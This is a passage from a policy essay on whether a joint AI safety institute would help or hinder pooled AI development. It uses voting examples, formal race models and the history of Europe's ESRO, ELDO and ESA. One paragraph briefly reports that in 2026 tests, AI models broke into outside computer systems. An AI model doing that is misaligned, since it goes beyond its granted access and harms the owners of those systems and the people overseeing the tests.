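Levy found that partial deals are most likely to block fuller ones when the two countries have similar amounts of capital and labour. Trade between similar countries gives people more variety without changing wages much, so the median voter gets an attractive part of free trade and has less reason to accept the rest. Liu later found, in *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, a comment on the paper, that Levy's model of production left firms' best level of output undetermined, and corrected this by adding a fixed cost. The comparison of *A*, *B* and *M* does not depend on how firms produce.

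The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a country has three voters and racing alone is worth 0 to each. The table gives invented payoffs for the alternatives.

| Voter | Joint safety institute | Pooled development |
|---|---|---|
| University scientist | 2 | 8 |
| Shopkeeper | 3 | 2 |
| AI company engineer | 1 | −2 |

If the country votes directly on whether to pool development or race alone, the scientist and the shopkeeper support pooling, and it passes by two votes to one. If the institute comes up first, it passes unanimously because all three voters gain from it. When pooling then comes to a vote, the shopkeeper joins the engineer in opposing it, because pooling is worth 2 to the shopkeeper and the institute is worth 3. Pooling loses by two votes to one, even though it is worth 8 to the three voters together, compared with 6 for the institute.

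The result reverses if the institute gives the shopkeeper a payoff of 1 instead of 3. The institute still passes unanimously, but pooling now passes too, because it raises the shopkeeper's payoff from 1 to 2. The outcome depends on whether the institute gives the deciding voter more than pooling would. A shopkeeper who mainly wants to know that somebody is testing the models may be satisfied with the institute, but one who worries about depending on American or Chinese companies will still want pooling.

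The example assumes that a simple majority decides and that voters compare each proposal with the current situation without looking ahead. It also assumes that the scientist, who would gain 6 by moving from the institute to pooling, can't pay the shopkeeper to change sides. Finally, it assumes that pooling replaces the institute. If a joint developer continued the institute's testing, the shopkeeper might lose nothing by switching.

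The most important assumption in Levy's model is that the payoffs stay the same while the institute operates, but people who hold the stepping-stone view expect them to change. If ten years of joint work showed that the partners protect secrets and pay their share, pooling might become worth 4 to the shopkeeper, and it would then pass. The model shows how a partial deal can block a fuller one, but it leaves out growing trust, so it can't be used to measure how much trust matters. Trade data and opinion experiments are better suited to that.

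Levy's result that partial deals never help also depends on there being a median voter whose preference settles every vote. Without one, an institute can lead to pooling even though nobody changes their mind. Suppose the scientist ranks pooling first, the institute second and racing last, while the shopkeeper ranks the institute first, racing second and pooling last. The engineer ranks racing first, pooling second and the institute last, because the institute would examine the company's secrets and offer nothing in return. Pooling loses a direct vote against racing, but the institute beats racing, and pooling then beats the institute. The shopkeeper ends up with their worst outcome, which they could have avoided by looking ahead and voting against the institute.

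### Research first or limits first

Frazier argues for putting international research before regulation. He describes a cycle in which researchers identify risks, regulators act on the findings, and the new rules lead to more research. In US car safety, his example, insurers and public bodies collect accident reports, engineers use them to design crash tests, and regulators update their standards. The next generation of cars then faces harder tests. He would rather see resources go into AI research than into designing an ideal regulator, and writes that governments can create a research body even if they fail to agree on a global regulator.

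Frazier prefers a body like the IPCC to one like CERN. Governments want their own countries to lead in AI, so he doubts they would pool enough computing power and talent for a central laboratory. An IPCC for AI would cost much less. It would bring experts together regularly to agree on what existing research shows.

Crash tests improve cars partly because a regulator can act on the results. AI has no international regulator, which weakens the comparison, because the research body would report to governments that could ignore it. Frazier answers that governments take part in the IPCC's work, which makes its findings harder for them to dismiss. He also cites the view that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, played a pivotal role in creating the UN climate convention. That is some evidence that joint research can lead to a treaty, but not that it can lead to a joint laboratory.

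Frazier's plan could even make a joint laboratory harder to set up. He expects governments to share more data, computing power and expertise if they know that these will not directly serve any other member's commercial or military aims. But a frontier model would have commercial and military uses as soon as it was ready, so before members could build one together, the institute would have to give up the assurance that had won their trust.

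Some campaigners for binding "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, want the opposite order: agree on the limits first, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Because they consider enforcement scarcer than research, they expect another research centre to do little to change companies' incentives. They also see a dilemma for any "CERN for AI". A new public laboratory is politically realistic but would start well behind the leading companies. Pausing the race and merging those companies into one project would do more for safety but is unlikely to happen. On this view, the campaign for a CERN for AI takes attention away from a treaty.

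Supporters of starting with a lighter institution cite the ozone and nuclear treaties as precedents. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and sharing information about the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now helps to verify. In both cases the lighter arrangement came first and did not prevent a stronger one, but the order of events can't show that it helped.

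Inspectorates have their own problems. Case studies in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, examine how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons responded to challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and conclude that any AI inspectorate must take the two agencies' weaknesses into account. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues that an agency that knew where the biggest data centres were and could inspect them would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

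Governments might be able to have both a joint project and an inspectorate. The two support each other in a proposal by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, as described by Future of Life Institute. Only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could build up large amounts of computing power, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce the rule. A joint project would then have less reason to fear secret competitors, because everyone else's computing would be under control.

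### Whether there was anything to displace

An institute can displace a deeper agreement only if governments could otherwise have reached one. In the voting example, suppose the shopkeeper's payoff from pooling is −1 instead of 2. Pooling then fails with or without an institute, so the institute displaces nothing and leaves the voters better off.

This reply also implies a limit on how much damage substitution can do. If a group of states has only a 4 per cent chance of pooling development without an institute, founding one can't lower the chance by more than 4 percentage points, however useful it is as an excuse not to pool. If the chance is 40 per cent, the loss could be as large as 40 points. The substitute view is therefore a more serious worry for close allies who could build AI together than for the United States and China. Functional spillover is also weakest between those two rivals,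 so an institute that included both might have little effect on pooling in either direction.

Although pooled development was impossible when governments founded the institute, a serious accident or a new government might later make it possible for a short time. Ministers who would rather avoid it could then offer to double the institute's budget instead, an alternative they would not have ready without an institute.

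An institute may also displace demand for regulation rather than for pooled development. Britain is the clearest example, although its institute is national, not joint. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in a speech in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. In the same speech, he said that the government would not "rush to regulate" and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand (ITPro, *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*). The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, contrasted this light-touch approach at home with Britain's activity abroad.

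Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed with Sunak's reasoning in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He pointed out that researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI works and map its main social and ethical risks. If understanding has to come before regulation, a government can always find something else it needs to understand first. But the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presents the institute's research as preparation for effective regulation and international governance, and does not suggest that it would replace them.

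Later events offer some support to both sides. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, praised the British institute's technical ability but found that it still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. That summer, models from OpenAI and Meta broke into outside computer systems during tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported afterwards that Britain was considering a legal requirement to test models before release but had not announced one. The institute had not ruled out regulation, and its staff could help carry out such a law. But by then nearly three years had passed, and the incidents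 had added to the pressure for a law.

Some critics also complain that weaker initiatives are displacing pooled AI research. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of borrowing terms such as "CERN for AI" for much less ambitious plans. It calls on willing countries to create a large research centre that deserves the name. The article criticises the Commission's AI initiatives in general, so it offers little evidence about safety institutes.

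Losing regulation could still indirectly make pooled development less likely. The MAGIC proposal, for example, depends on a ban on large training runs elsewhere. If a safety institute weakened support for such a ban, companies could keep building their own models and governments would lose a strong reason to join MAGIC. This could happen even if the voters who had wanted the ban had never heard of a joint laboratory.

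## What formal models say shared safety research does to a race

A joint institute could also change the race. If its research makes AI safer to build, developers may cause fewer disasters, or they may build faster because they have less to fear. Economists and political scientists have modeled both possibilities mathematically. Their models address the narrower question of whether joint research makes a continued race safer, not whether the racers will ever build AI together.

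### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

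A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth *se*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Disaster is more likely with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*). It is less likely with a higher μ, because winning then depends more on capability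 than on cutting safety.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. With two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader drops precautions if its rival is close behind. An institute that published comparative test results would give its members such information, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

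The model doesn't include safety research, but adding it is easy. If an institute halved how much precautions slow development, that would have the same effect as doubling μ, and risk would fall or stay at zero. Research that makes shortcuts less dangerous has a less predictable effect.

### When developers spend safety on speed

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states learning about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may win first.

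Making the powerful version safer directly reduces the risk of a given decision to deploy it. It can also lead a state to deploy a version it would previously have considered too dangerous, which puts pressure on its rival to do the same. Economists call this second effect "risk compensation".

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, the states can settle on a cautious equilibrium in which neither deploys anything unless the laggard catches up, and even then they use the weaker version. Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety advance that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further advances would make it less likely, because the states would already be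 taking the riskiest option at every stage.

In this model, less enmity between states never increases the danger, but it means safety research has to achieve more before it helps. Hostile states may already be deploying their most powerful systems, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. States on better terms may be holding back, and a small improvement can lead them to stop. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it would reduce the danger substantially. That advice might be awkward for a joint institute of friendly governments, which would normally publish as it went along.

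Risk compensation can happen without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk, and later ones greatly reduced crashes per flight because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

The effect on risk therefore depends on how much developers can still gain by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a related model by Robert Trager and others, describes a "performance boundary" at which developers would find it prohibitively expensive to improve performance further. Developers at the boundary can't trade a safety gain for speed, so risk falls. Developers far from it can trade away some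 or all of the gain. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk very unlikely in practice. It requires both an improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding who wins.

### A break-even example

A small addition to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how a safety gain can disappear. Take two teams with μ = 1 and enmity 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Let *u* = 1 − *s* measure the shortcuts each team takes to go faster, and let *h* be the danger of a given shortcut, so that the chance of disaster is *R* = *h* × *u*. At first *h* is 1, each team chooses *u* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

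An institute then shares a result that halves the danger of every shortcut, so *h* falls to 0.5. If the teams change nothing, the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. If both speed up by raising *u* to 0.8, it is 40 per cent. At *u* = 1 it is back to 50 per cent, because the teams take twice as many shortcuts and each is half as dangerous. In general, risk falls only if *u* grows by a smaller factor than 1/*h*.

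The model also predicts how many precautions the teams will drop. Taking ε more shortcuts raises a team's chance of winning by ε, and a win is worth 1 − *R*. It also adds *h*ε to the danger in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − *R* = *h*/2, so *R* = 1 − *h*/2. Making shortcuts safer therefore increases the total risk while the teams still have precautions to drop. Once no precautions are left, *u* stays at 1 and *R* equals *h*.

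| Danger of a shortcut (*h*) | Risk if the teams change nothing | Shortcuts they choose (*u*) | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 1.00 | 25% |

A modest reduction in the danger of shortcuts raises the overall risk of the race. Halving the danger leaves the overall risk unchanged, and a larger reduction lowers it because the teams have no precautions left to give up. The same research has worse results when the teams are friendlier. At an enmity of 0.5, they start with no shortcuts and no risk, but after the halving they take every shortcut and the risk rises to 50 per cent.

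These figures illustrate the logic and aren't a forecast. The example assumes that research makes every shortcut safer by the same proportion, one of the restrictive assumptions behind Modeling Cooperation's unlikely case.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer work is more favourable to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. The starting numbers come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way.

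In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the labs keep the same pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain, so shared research would still be worth having on these figures.

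A common limit on speed reduces the risk much more. The limit that suits the three labs best extends the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. Even a limit restricted to delaying them by at most a year cuts it to 47 per cent. Most of the case for such a limit remains even with better safety research, so governments should not conclude from better research alone that they no longer need to coordinate.

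Gan also considers the case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Sharing safety findings doesn't have this effect, because a lab can still profit from arriving first. Pooled development would resemble full publication among its members, since they would all be working on the same model, but they would still compete with outsiders. Gan warns of similar limits to publication, which in practice would come late, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

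*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the type of safety progress matters. In its model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed up to 1, while a safe limit on capability rises at speed *g*. If either firm goes above the limit, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest version, this risk has a constant rate λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

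The firms can then sustain "pacing", in which they advance together along the safe limit, if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). All-out racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1, λ = 0.6 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could end up either pacing or racing. If shared research raises *g* to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium because firms that stay within the limit now give up less growth.

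Lowering λ has the opposite effect. If *g* stays at 0.5 and research cuts λ from 0.6 to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer possible. An institute would therefore do more good if it sped up the rise of the safe limit than if it made exceeding the limit less dangerous. But if the danger grows steadily as capabilities pull ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can build.

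Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. In their model, pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can gain a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Their model is closer to a long race between AI developers, and an institute with access to unreleased models could monitor those developers.

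In the most pessimistic of the recent models, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Because these players already ignore the risk, they would not cancel out the benefits of safety research by speeding up.

### Knowledge as a reward for staying out

A leading state could also share knowledge to persuade a rival not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

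Paying the laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing discoveries with it. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

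The outcome also depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and the prize for finishing first is also high, a deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain.

Such a deal could be made through a joint institute, but test methods and safety findings alone may be too small a reward, and Stafford and Trager do not model safety research. If the deal succeeded, the race would end without the two sides pooling anything, because the leader would build the most powerful systems alone and the laggard would receive some of the benefits.

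### Enmity, rivals and institutions

In these models, the racers' goals are fixed before the race begins. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, and halving enmity in their model prevents more disasters than many technical advances would. But the modeller chooses the value of enmity, *e*. The stepping-stone view depends on whether ten years in a shared laboratory would lower it, which the equations don't cover. The models also leave out voters, so they can't show whether an institute makes a continued race politically easier to defend.

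In these models, pooled development also does little more than change the number of teams, *n*. A merger of two existing developers lowers *n* and usually makes the race safer, while a joint project by several countries without a frontier model raises *n*. With enmity 1, μ = 1 and no information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

The new entrant's priorities could change that result. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which adding firms also makes the race riskier. But in their model, a government-sponsored project committed to safety over speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A safety institute could not influence the race in this way because it is not a competitor.

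Institutions may also create demands that nobody had when they were founded. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that his proposed inspectorate could grow out of the Network and would also support research and share benefits. He expects the first arrangements to create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. This expectation is untested, and all three pressures lead towards stricter common rules. His plan for the United States and its allies to build frontier AI together begins with a separate pilot project.

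## From ESRO and ELDO to the European Space Agency

Case histories can show the steps by which a research body grew into a joint developer, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people prefer to study research bodies that led to something big. If one research body in twenty grows into a joint developer and historians write only about that one, such growth will look normal.

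The European Space Agency (ESA) is one such case, since it develops rockets and satellites for its members and grew partly out of a research body. In 1964 Western European governments set up the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) to build satellites for scientists and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket. ESRO is more like a joint safety institute, and ELDO is more like pooled AI development. The parallel is loose, because ESRO bought and flew complex hardware from the start, whereas a safety institute might never train a model.

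Scientists had first imagined a single organisation for both jobs, but by the end of 1960 they and the politicians had accepted two. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, recount an argument about whether the two should even have headquarters near each other. The British physicist Harrie Massey wanted to keep the scientific body away from the "commercial" one. Austria feared that close ties with ELDO would limit ESRO's freedom to buy American rockets.

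According to Badenoch's *ESRO and ELDO*, eight countries stayed out of ELDO. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland objected that a rocket differs little from a missile, and others worried about the cost. Four of the eight (Denmark, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) still joined ESRO, so they were willing to do joint research but not to build a technology with military uses.

### A rocket in national pieces

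ELDO's founders wanted to draw Britain closer to its neighbours and give national firms experience with advanced technology. They had no particular use in mind for the rocket, called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, Blue Streak, which it had developed as a military missile. France built the second stage and West Germany the third, while Italy worked on a test satellite and Belgium on tracking equipment. Each government's agency placed the contracts with its own country's firms, so ELDO's secretariat had little power over the people building the rocket.

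Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* counts ten ELDO flights between 1964 and 1970, with limited results. Serious trouble began in 1967, when ELDO started flying working upper stages.

| Flight | Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| F6/1 | August 1967 | The French second stage malfunctioned |
| F6/2 | December 1967 | The second stage malfunctioned again |
| F7 | November 1968 | The German third stage stopped five seconds after ignition |
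| F8 | July 1969 | The third stage failed because of an electrical fault |
| F9 | June 1970 | The third stage lost thrust and the nose cover stayed on |
| F11 | November 1971 | The guidance computer failed and the rocket broke up |

Costs rose as well. In July 1966 ministers capped ELDO's total spending at 626 million accounting units, the unit used in European space budgets and worth one US dollar in 1962. The cap included a reserve of 107 million. Within 18 months only 22 million of the reserve remained, and in May 1968 a working group expected a final bill of 710 to 770 million. Britain refused to pay anything above the cap because it saw no economic use for the rocket. Officials from the member states admitted that a European launcher cost more than twice as much to produce as its American equivalent.

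After the 1971 failure, General Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency and ELDO's incoming secretary general, led an inquiry. It found that firms treated ELDO's staff as bureaucrats rather than as engineers with authority over the project, and that some of the most basic technical documents did not exist. Two German firms had wired the upper and lower parts of the third stage without following elementary rules, such as keeping strong signals away from weak ones, and nobody had taken responsibility for the connection between the two parts. The guidance computer was a prototype from a British fighter aircraft programme.

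The inquiry judged the rocket unfit to fly but thought ELDO could launch again in the summer of 1973 if it had another 21 to 27 million units and real power over its contractors. On this account, the way governments had divided the work did more damage than the difficulty of rocketry. A joint AI project could fail in the same way if one ministry controlled the data, another the training software and a third the computing cluster.

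### ESRO's budget and contracts

ESRO cost less than half as much. Britain had just tried and failed to impose a firm limit on spending at CERN, so it insisted on one for ESRO before it would join. The founders capped spending at 306 million units over eight years, and every member had to agree to the total for each three-year period. Krige and Russo find that space scientists put up little resistance. Many expected their own governments to pay for national programmes, and NASA, the American space agency, had offered to launch foreign experiments.

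ESRO's management was weak at first too. In the year from November 1965, its finance committee of national delegates held 20 meetings totalling 54 days and spent much of that time on individual contracts. J. H. Bannier, a Dutch science administrator who had chaired CERN's council, led a review in 1967 and recommended giving ESRO's staff more authority. For example, he proposed letting them award competitive contracts worth up to 500,000 units, five times the old limit, without asking the committee. Under his rules, the committee would have had to consider 12 contracts in 1966 instead of 53. Governments accepted most of his plan.

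Members also argued about who got the contracts. They adopted the principle of "just return", under which a country's share of ESRO's contracts should match its share of the budget. By 1965 French firms had nearly half of the technically interesting work, and the Netherlands, which hosted ESRO's main engineering centre, had about twice its due share of all contracts, mostly for simple work. ESRO therefore counted advanced contracts at full value and building contracts at a quarter of their value. It could also choose a bid up to 10 per cent above the cheapest acceptable one if that spread the work more fairly.

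Hermann Bondi, who became director general in November 1967, promised that by 1971 every member would get at least 70 per cent of its ideal share. A country that paid a tenth of the budget could then count on at least 7 per cent of the weighted contracts. Firms responded by forming three consortia, each of which had members in several countries and bid as a group. ESRO could therefore divide the work among its members and still hold one lead contractor responsible for each satellite.

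CERN had no such rule because governments did not expect its technology to have much industrial value. They did expect space technology to be valuable to industry, and would presumably expect the same of AI.

ESRO put three satellites into orbit between May and December 1968, the last six days after Europa's F7 flight failed. But two larger satellites turned out to cost two or three times the original estimate, and Italy, unhappy with its share of the work, blocked ESRO's 1968 budget. Bondi got round this by treating one of the two satellites as a special project that only willing members paid for.

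### The first package deal, 1971

By the late 1960s governments cared less about space science than about satellites for telephone calls, television, weather forecasting and air traffic control. ESRO's engineers could design these, but members disagreed about whether Europe needed its own rocket to launch them.

In November 1968 Anthony Wedgwood Benn, Britain's technology minister, offered to help pay for communications satellites if the other ELDO members released Britain from its commitments to the organisation. He called this "a conscious switch of resources". In April 1969 Britain agreed to pay £11 million more towards the Europa rocket and took no part in planning its successor.

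In October 1969 NASA invited Europe to join the programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. A year later, American officials told European ministers that if Europe made a substantial contribution, the United States would launch European satellites for any peaceful purpose consistent with existing agreements. They mentioned a figure of $1 billion. One of those agreements concerned Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications. The American promise would lapse if two-thirds of Intelsat's members decided that a European communications system would harm it economically.

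British ministers concluded that they could rely on American rockets. French ministers heard the same terms and concluded that Europe needed its own.

The dispute nearly destroyed ESRO. In November 1970 only Belgium, France and West Germany would support a full programme of satellites, launchers and work with NASA, and they threatened to set up a separate organisation. They also blocked part of ESRO's future budget and proposed cutting its three-year science spending from 112 to 70 million units. France threatened to leave, Britain and then Sweden said they might too, and Bondi warned that ESRO would break up.

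Giampiero Puppi, the new chairman of ESRO's council, spent the first half of 1971 negotiating a compromise, which the council adopted that December. All members would pay for science satellites but could choose which other programmes to join, an arrangement later written into ESA's Convention. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy together guaranteed 70 million units of account a year for communications, weather and air traffic satellites from 1974 to 1980, so that smaller countries would not have to cover the cost.

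Cuts to science funded much of this. Scientific satellites would get 27 million units a year, although most delegations had considered 35 million the minimum for a worthwhile programme and the scientists had wanted at least 43 million. ESRO also gave up its rocket range in Sweden and ended research at its laboratory in Italy.

### The second package deal, 1973

The first deal left the launcher question open, and Europa's failure in November 1971 made it urgent. Three governments wanted three different things.

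West Germany wanted to work with NASA. By June 1972 the Americans had withdrawn most of the projects they had offered, and the only interesting one left was a laboratory, later called Spacelab, that would fly inside the Space Shuttle. The German government, disappointed by the Europa rocket, thought its firms could learn more about managing large systems from Spacelab. It also considered a European rocket too expensive for the few satellites the United States was likely to refuse to launch.

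France wanted a European rocket. In September 1972 NASA said it would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, without conditions only if the satellite was purely experimental. Commercial use would require clearance under the Intelsat rules. The French space agency, CNES, had designed a cheaper launcher, later named Ariane, whose first stage came from ELDO's plans for Europa III. In December 1972 France offered to pay most of Ariane's cost and carry the risk if its partners paid 40 per cent.

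Britain wanted Marots, a communications satellite for shipping. Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible for space, also proposed merging ESRO and ELDO into one agency and letting each member decide how much to pay towards each project. Ministers agreed in principle to the single agency in December 1972, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 July 1973 vol 860 cc111-2W* (1973). ELDO abandoned Europa III at the end of that month and stopped work on Europa II in April 1973, when the next rocket was already on its way to the launch site in French Guiana.

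Each of the three governments would support the others' projects only if it got its own. Heseltine later told Parliament that French support for Marots was part of a package that had to be accepted or rejected as a whole (Hansard's *HC Deb 16 October 1973 vol 861 c50W* (1973)). Ministers met on 12 July 1973, failed to agree, and met again on 31 July, two weeks before NASA's deadline for Spacelab. Italy's government still could not say what it would pay. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister in the chair, met each delegation separately and asked for the highest figure it could offer. The offers still fell short, so the ministers assigned the missing money to "Italy and others" and signed at five in the morning.

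Krige and Russo list what each country promised:

| | Ariane | Spacelab | Marots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost (million units) | 445 | 308 | about 60 |
| France | 62.5% | 10% | 15% |
| West Germany | about 18.5% | 52.55% | 20% |
| Britain | about 2.5% | 6.3% | 56% |
| Belgium | 5% | 4.2% | 1% |
| Denmark, Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland | 4.65% | 5.85% | 0% |
| "Italy and others" | 6% | 21.1% | 8% |

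Half of the German money for Ariane depended on a later review. On these figures France would pay about 278 million units for Ariane and 31 million for Spacelab, while West Germany would pay about 162 million for Spacelab. Each project had one government that paid more than half of the cost and badly wanted it to succeed. France also insisted that CNES run the Ariane programme and that a French firm or French-led consortium be the main contractor, so the new rocket would have the central authority Europa had lacked.

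Ten governments signed ESA's Convention in May 1975. *Fifty years of European cooperation in space* (2014), Energy Daily's reprint of an ESA notice about a later book by Krige, attributes the merger to ESRO's tight budget, ELDO's troubles and a shift towards working with NASA.

### Whether ESRO was a stepping stone

ESRO clearly made ESA easier to set up, because governments could start their projects through ESRO before the new agency existed. The launcher agreement, Tractatenblad's *Arrangement between certain European Governments and the European Space Research Organisation* (1974), placed Ariane under ESRO, which had begun as a purely scientific body. The Spacelab agreement did the same for Spacelab. Roy Gibson, ESRO's last head and ESA's first, told SpaceNews that ESA "would have had a hard time coming into being" without ESRO. He had an interest in saying so, but he was himself one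 of the staff who moved from ESRO to ESA.

Denmark, Spain and Switzerland had refused to join ELDO, but after almost a decade of working together in ESRO, they promised money for Ariane. The stepping-stone view predicts this kind of change. However, their combined share was only 3.65 per cent, or about 16 million units, and they could now choose how much to pay, which may have mattered more than any trust they had gained.

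Communications satellites are the best support for the stepping-stone view, because a research body went on to develop something for practical use. ESRO could take on the work because its engineers had flown satellites and managed large contracts. But European governments first discussed a joint communications satellite in 1963, and the first one to enter regular service did not launch until June 1983, on an Ariane rocket. Krige and Russo blame politics, uncertain demand and cumbersome decision-making, and find no major delay caused by technical problems. A joint AI project that took twenty years would produce a model long after its rivals had released newer ones.

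The rocket itself owed much less to ESRO. Governments had started building one together the year ESRO opened, so joint development began at the same time as joint research. ESRO's scientists could buy American launches and did not need a European rocket, so their research created little functional spillover towards one. Ariane's first stage came from ELDO's plans and its design from CNES. ELDO also left a launch base in French Guiana. Europa's failures taught engineers there to prepare rocket stages well away from the launch pad, according to CNES's *Europa 2 launch zone*. ELDO's failed attempt at pooled development taught governments more about building a rocket together than ESRO's successful research did.

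France wanted the rocket mainly because the United States might refuse to launch a commercial rival to Intelsat. Euratom's members, by contrast, bought American reactors instead of developing one together. The difference may be that the United States was eager to sell reactors but attached conditions to launches. If so, fear of losing access to American AI models would make countries without a frontier AI company more likely to build a model together, whether or not they had a safety institute.

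Britain's behaviour gives the substitute view some support. ESRO gave Britain another space programme to fund, so Benn could leave the rocket programme while still presenting his country as a committed partner in space. But Britain had already threatened to withdraw from ELDO in 1966, before ESRO had launched a satellite, because it objected to the rocket's economics. ESRO made leaving easier but probably did not cause it. France and Belgium, by contrast, used ESRO's science budget as leverage to get a launcher. Pooled development eventually took money from research, which is not what we would expect if the substitute view were right.

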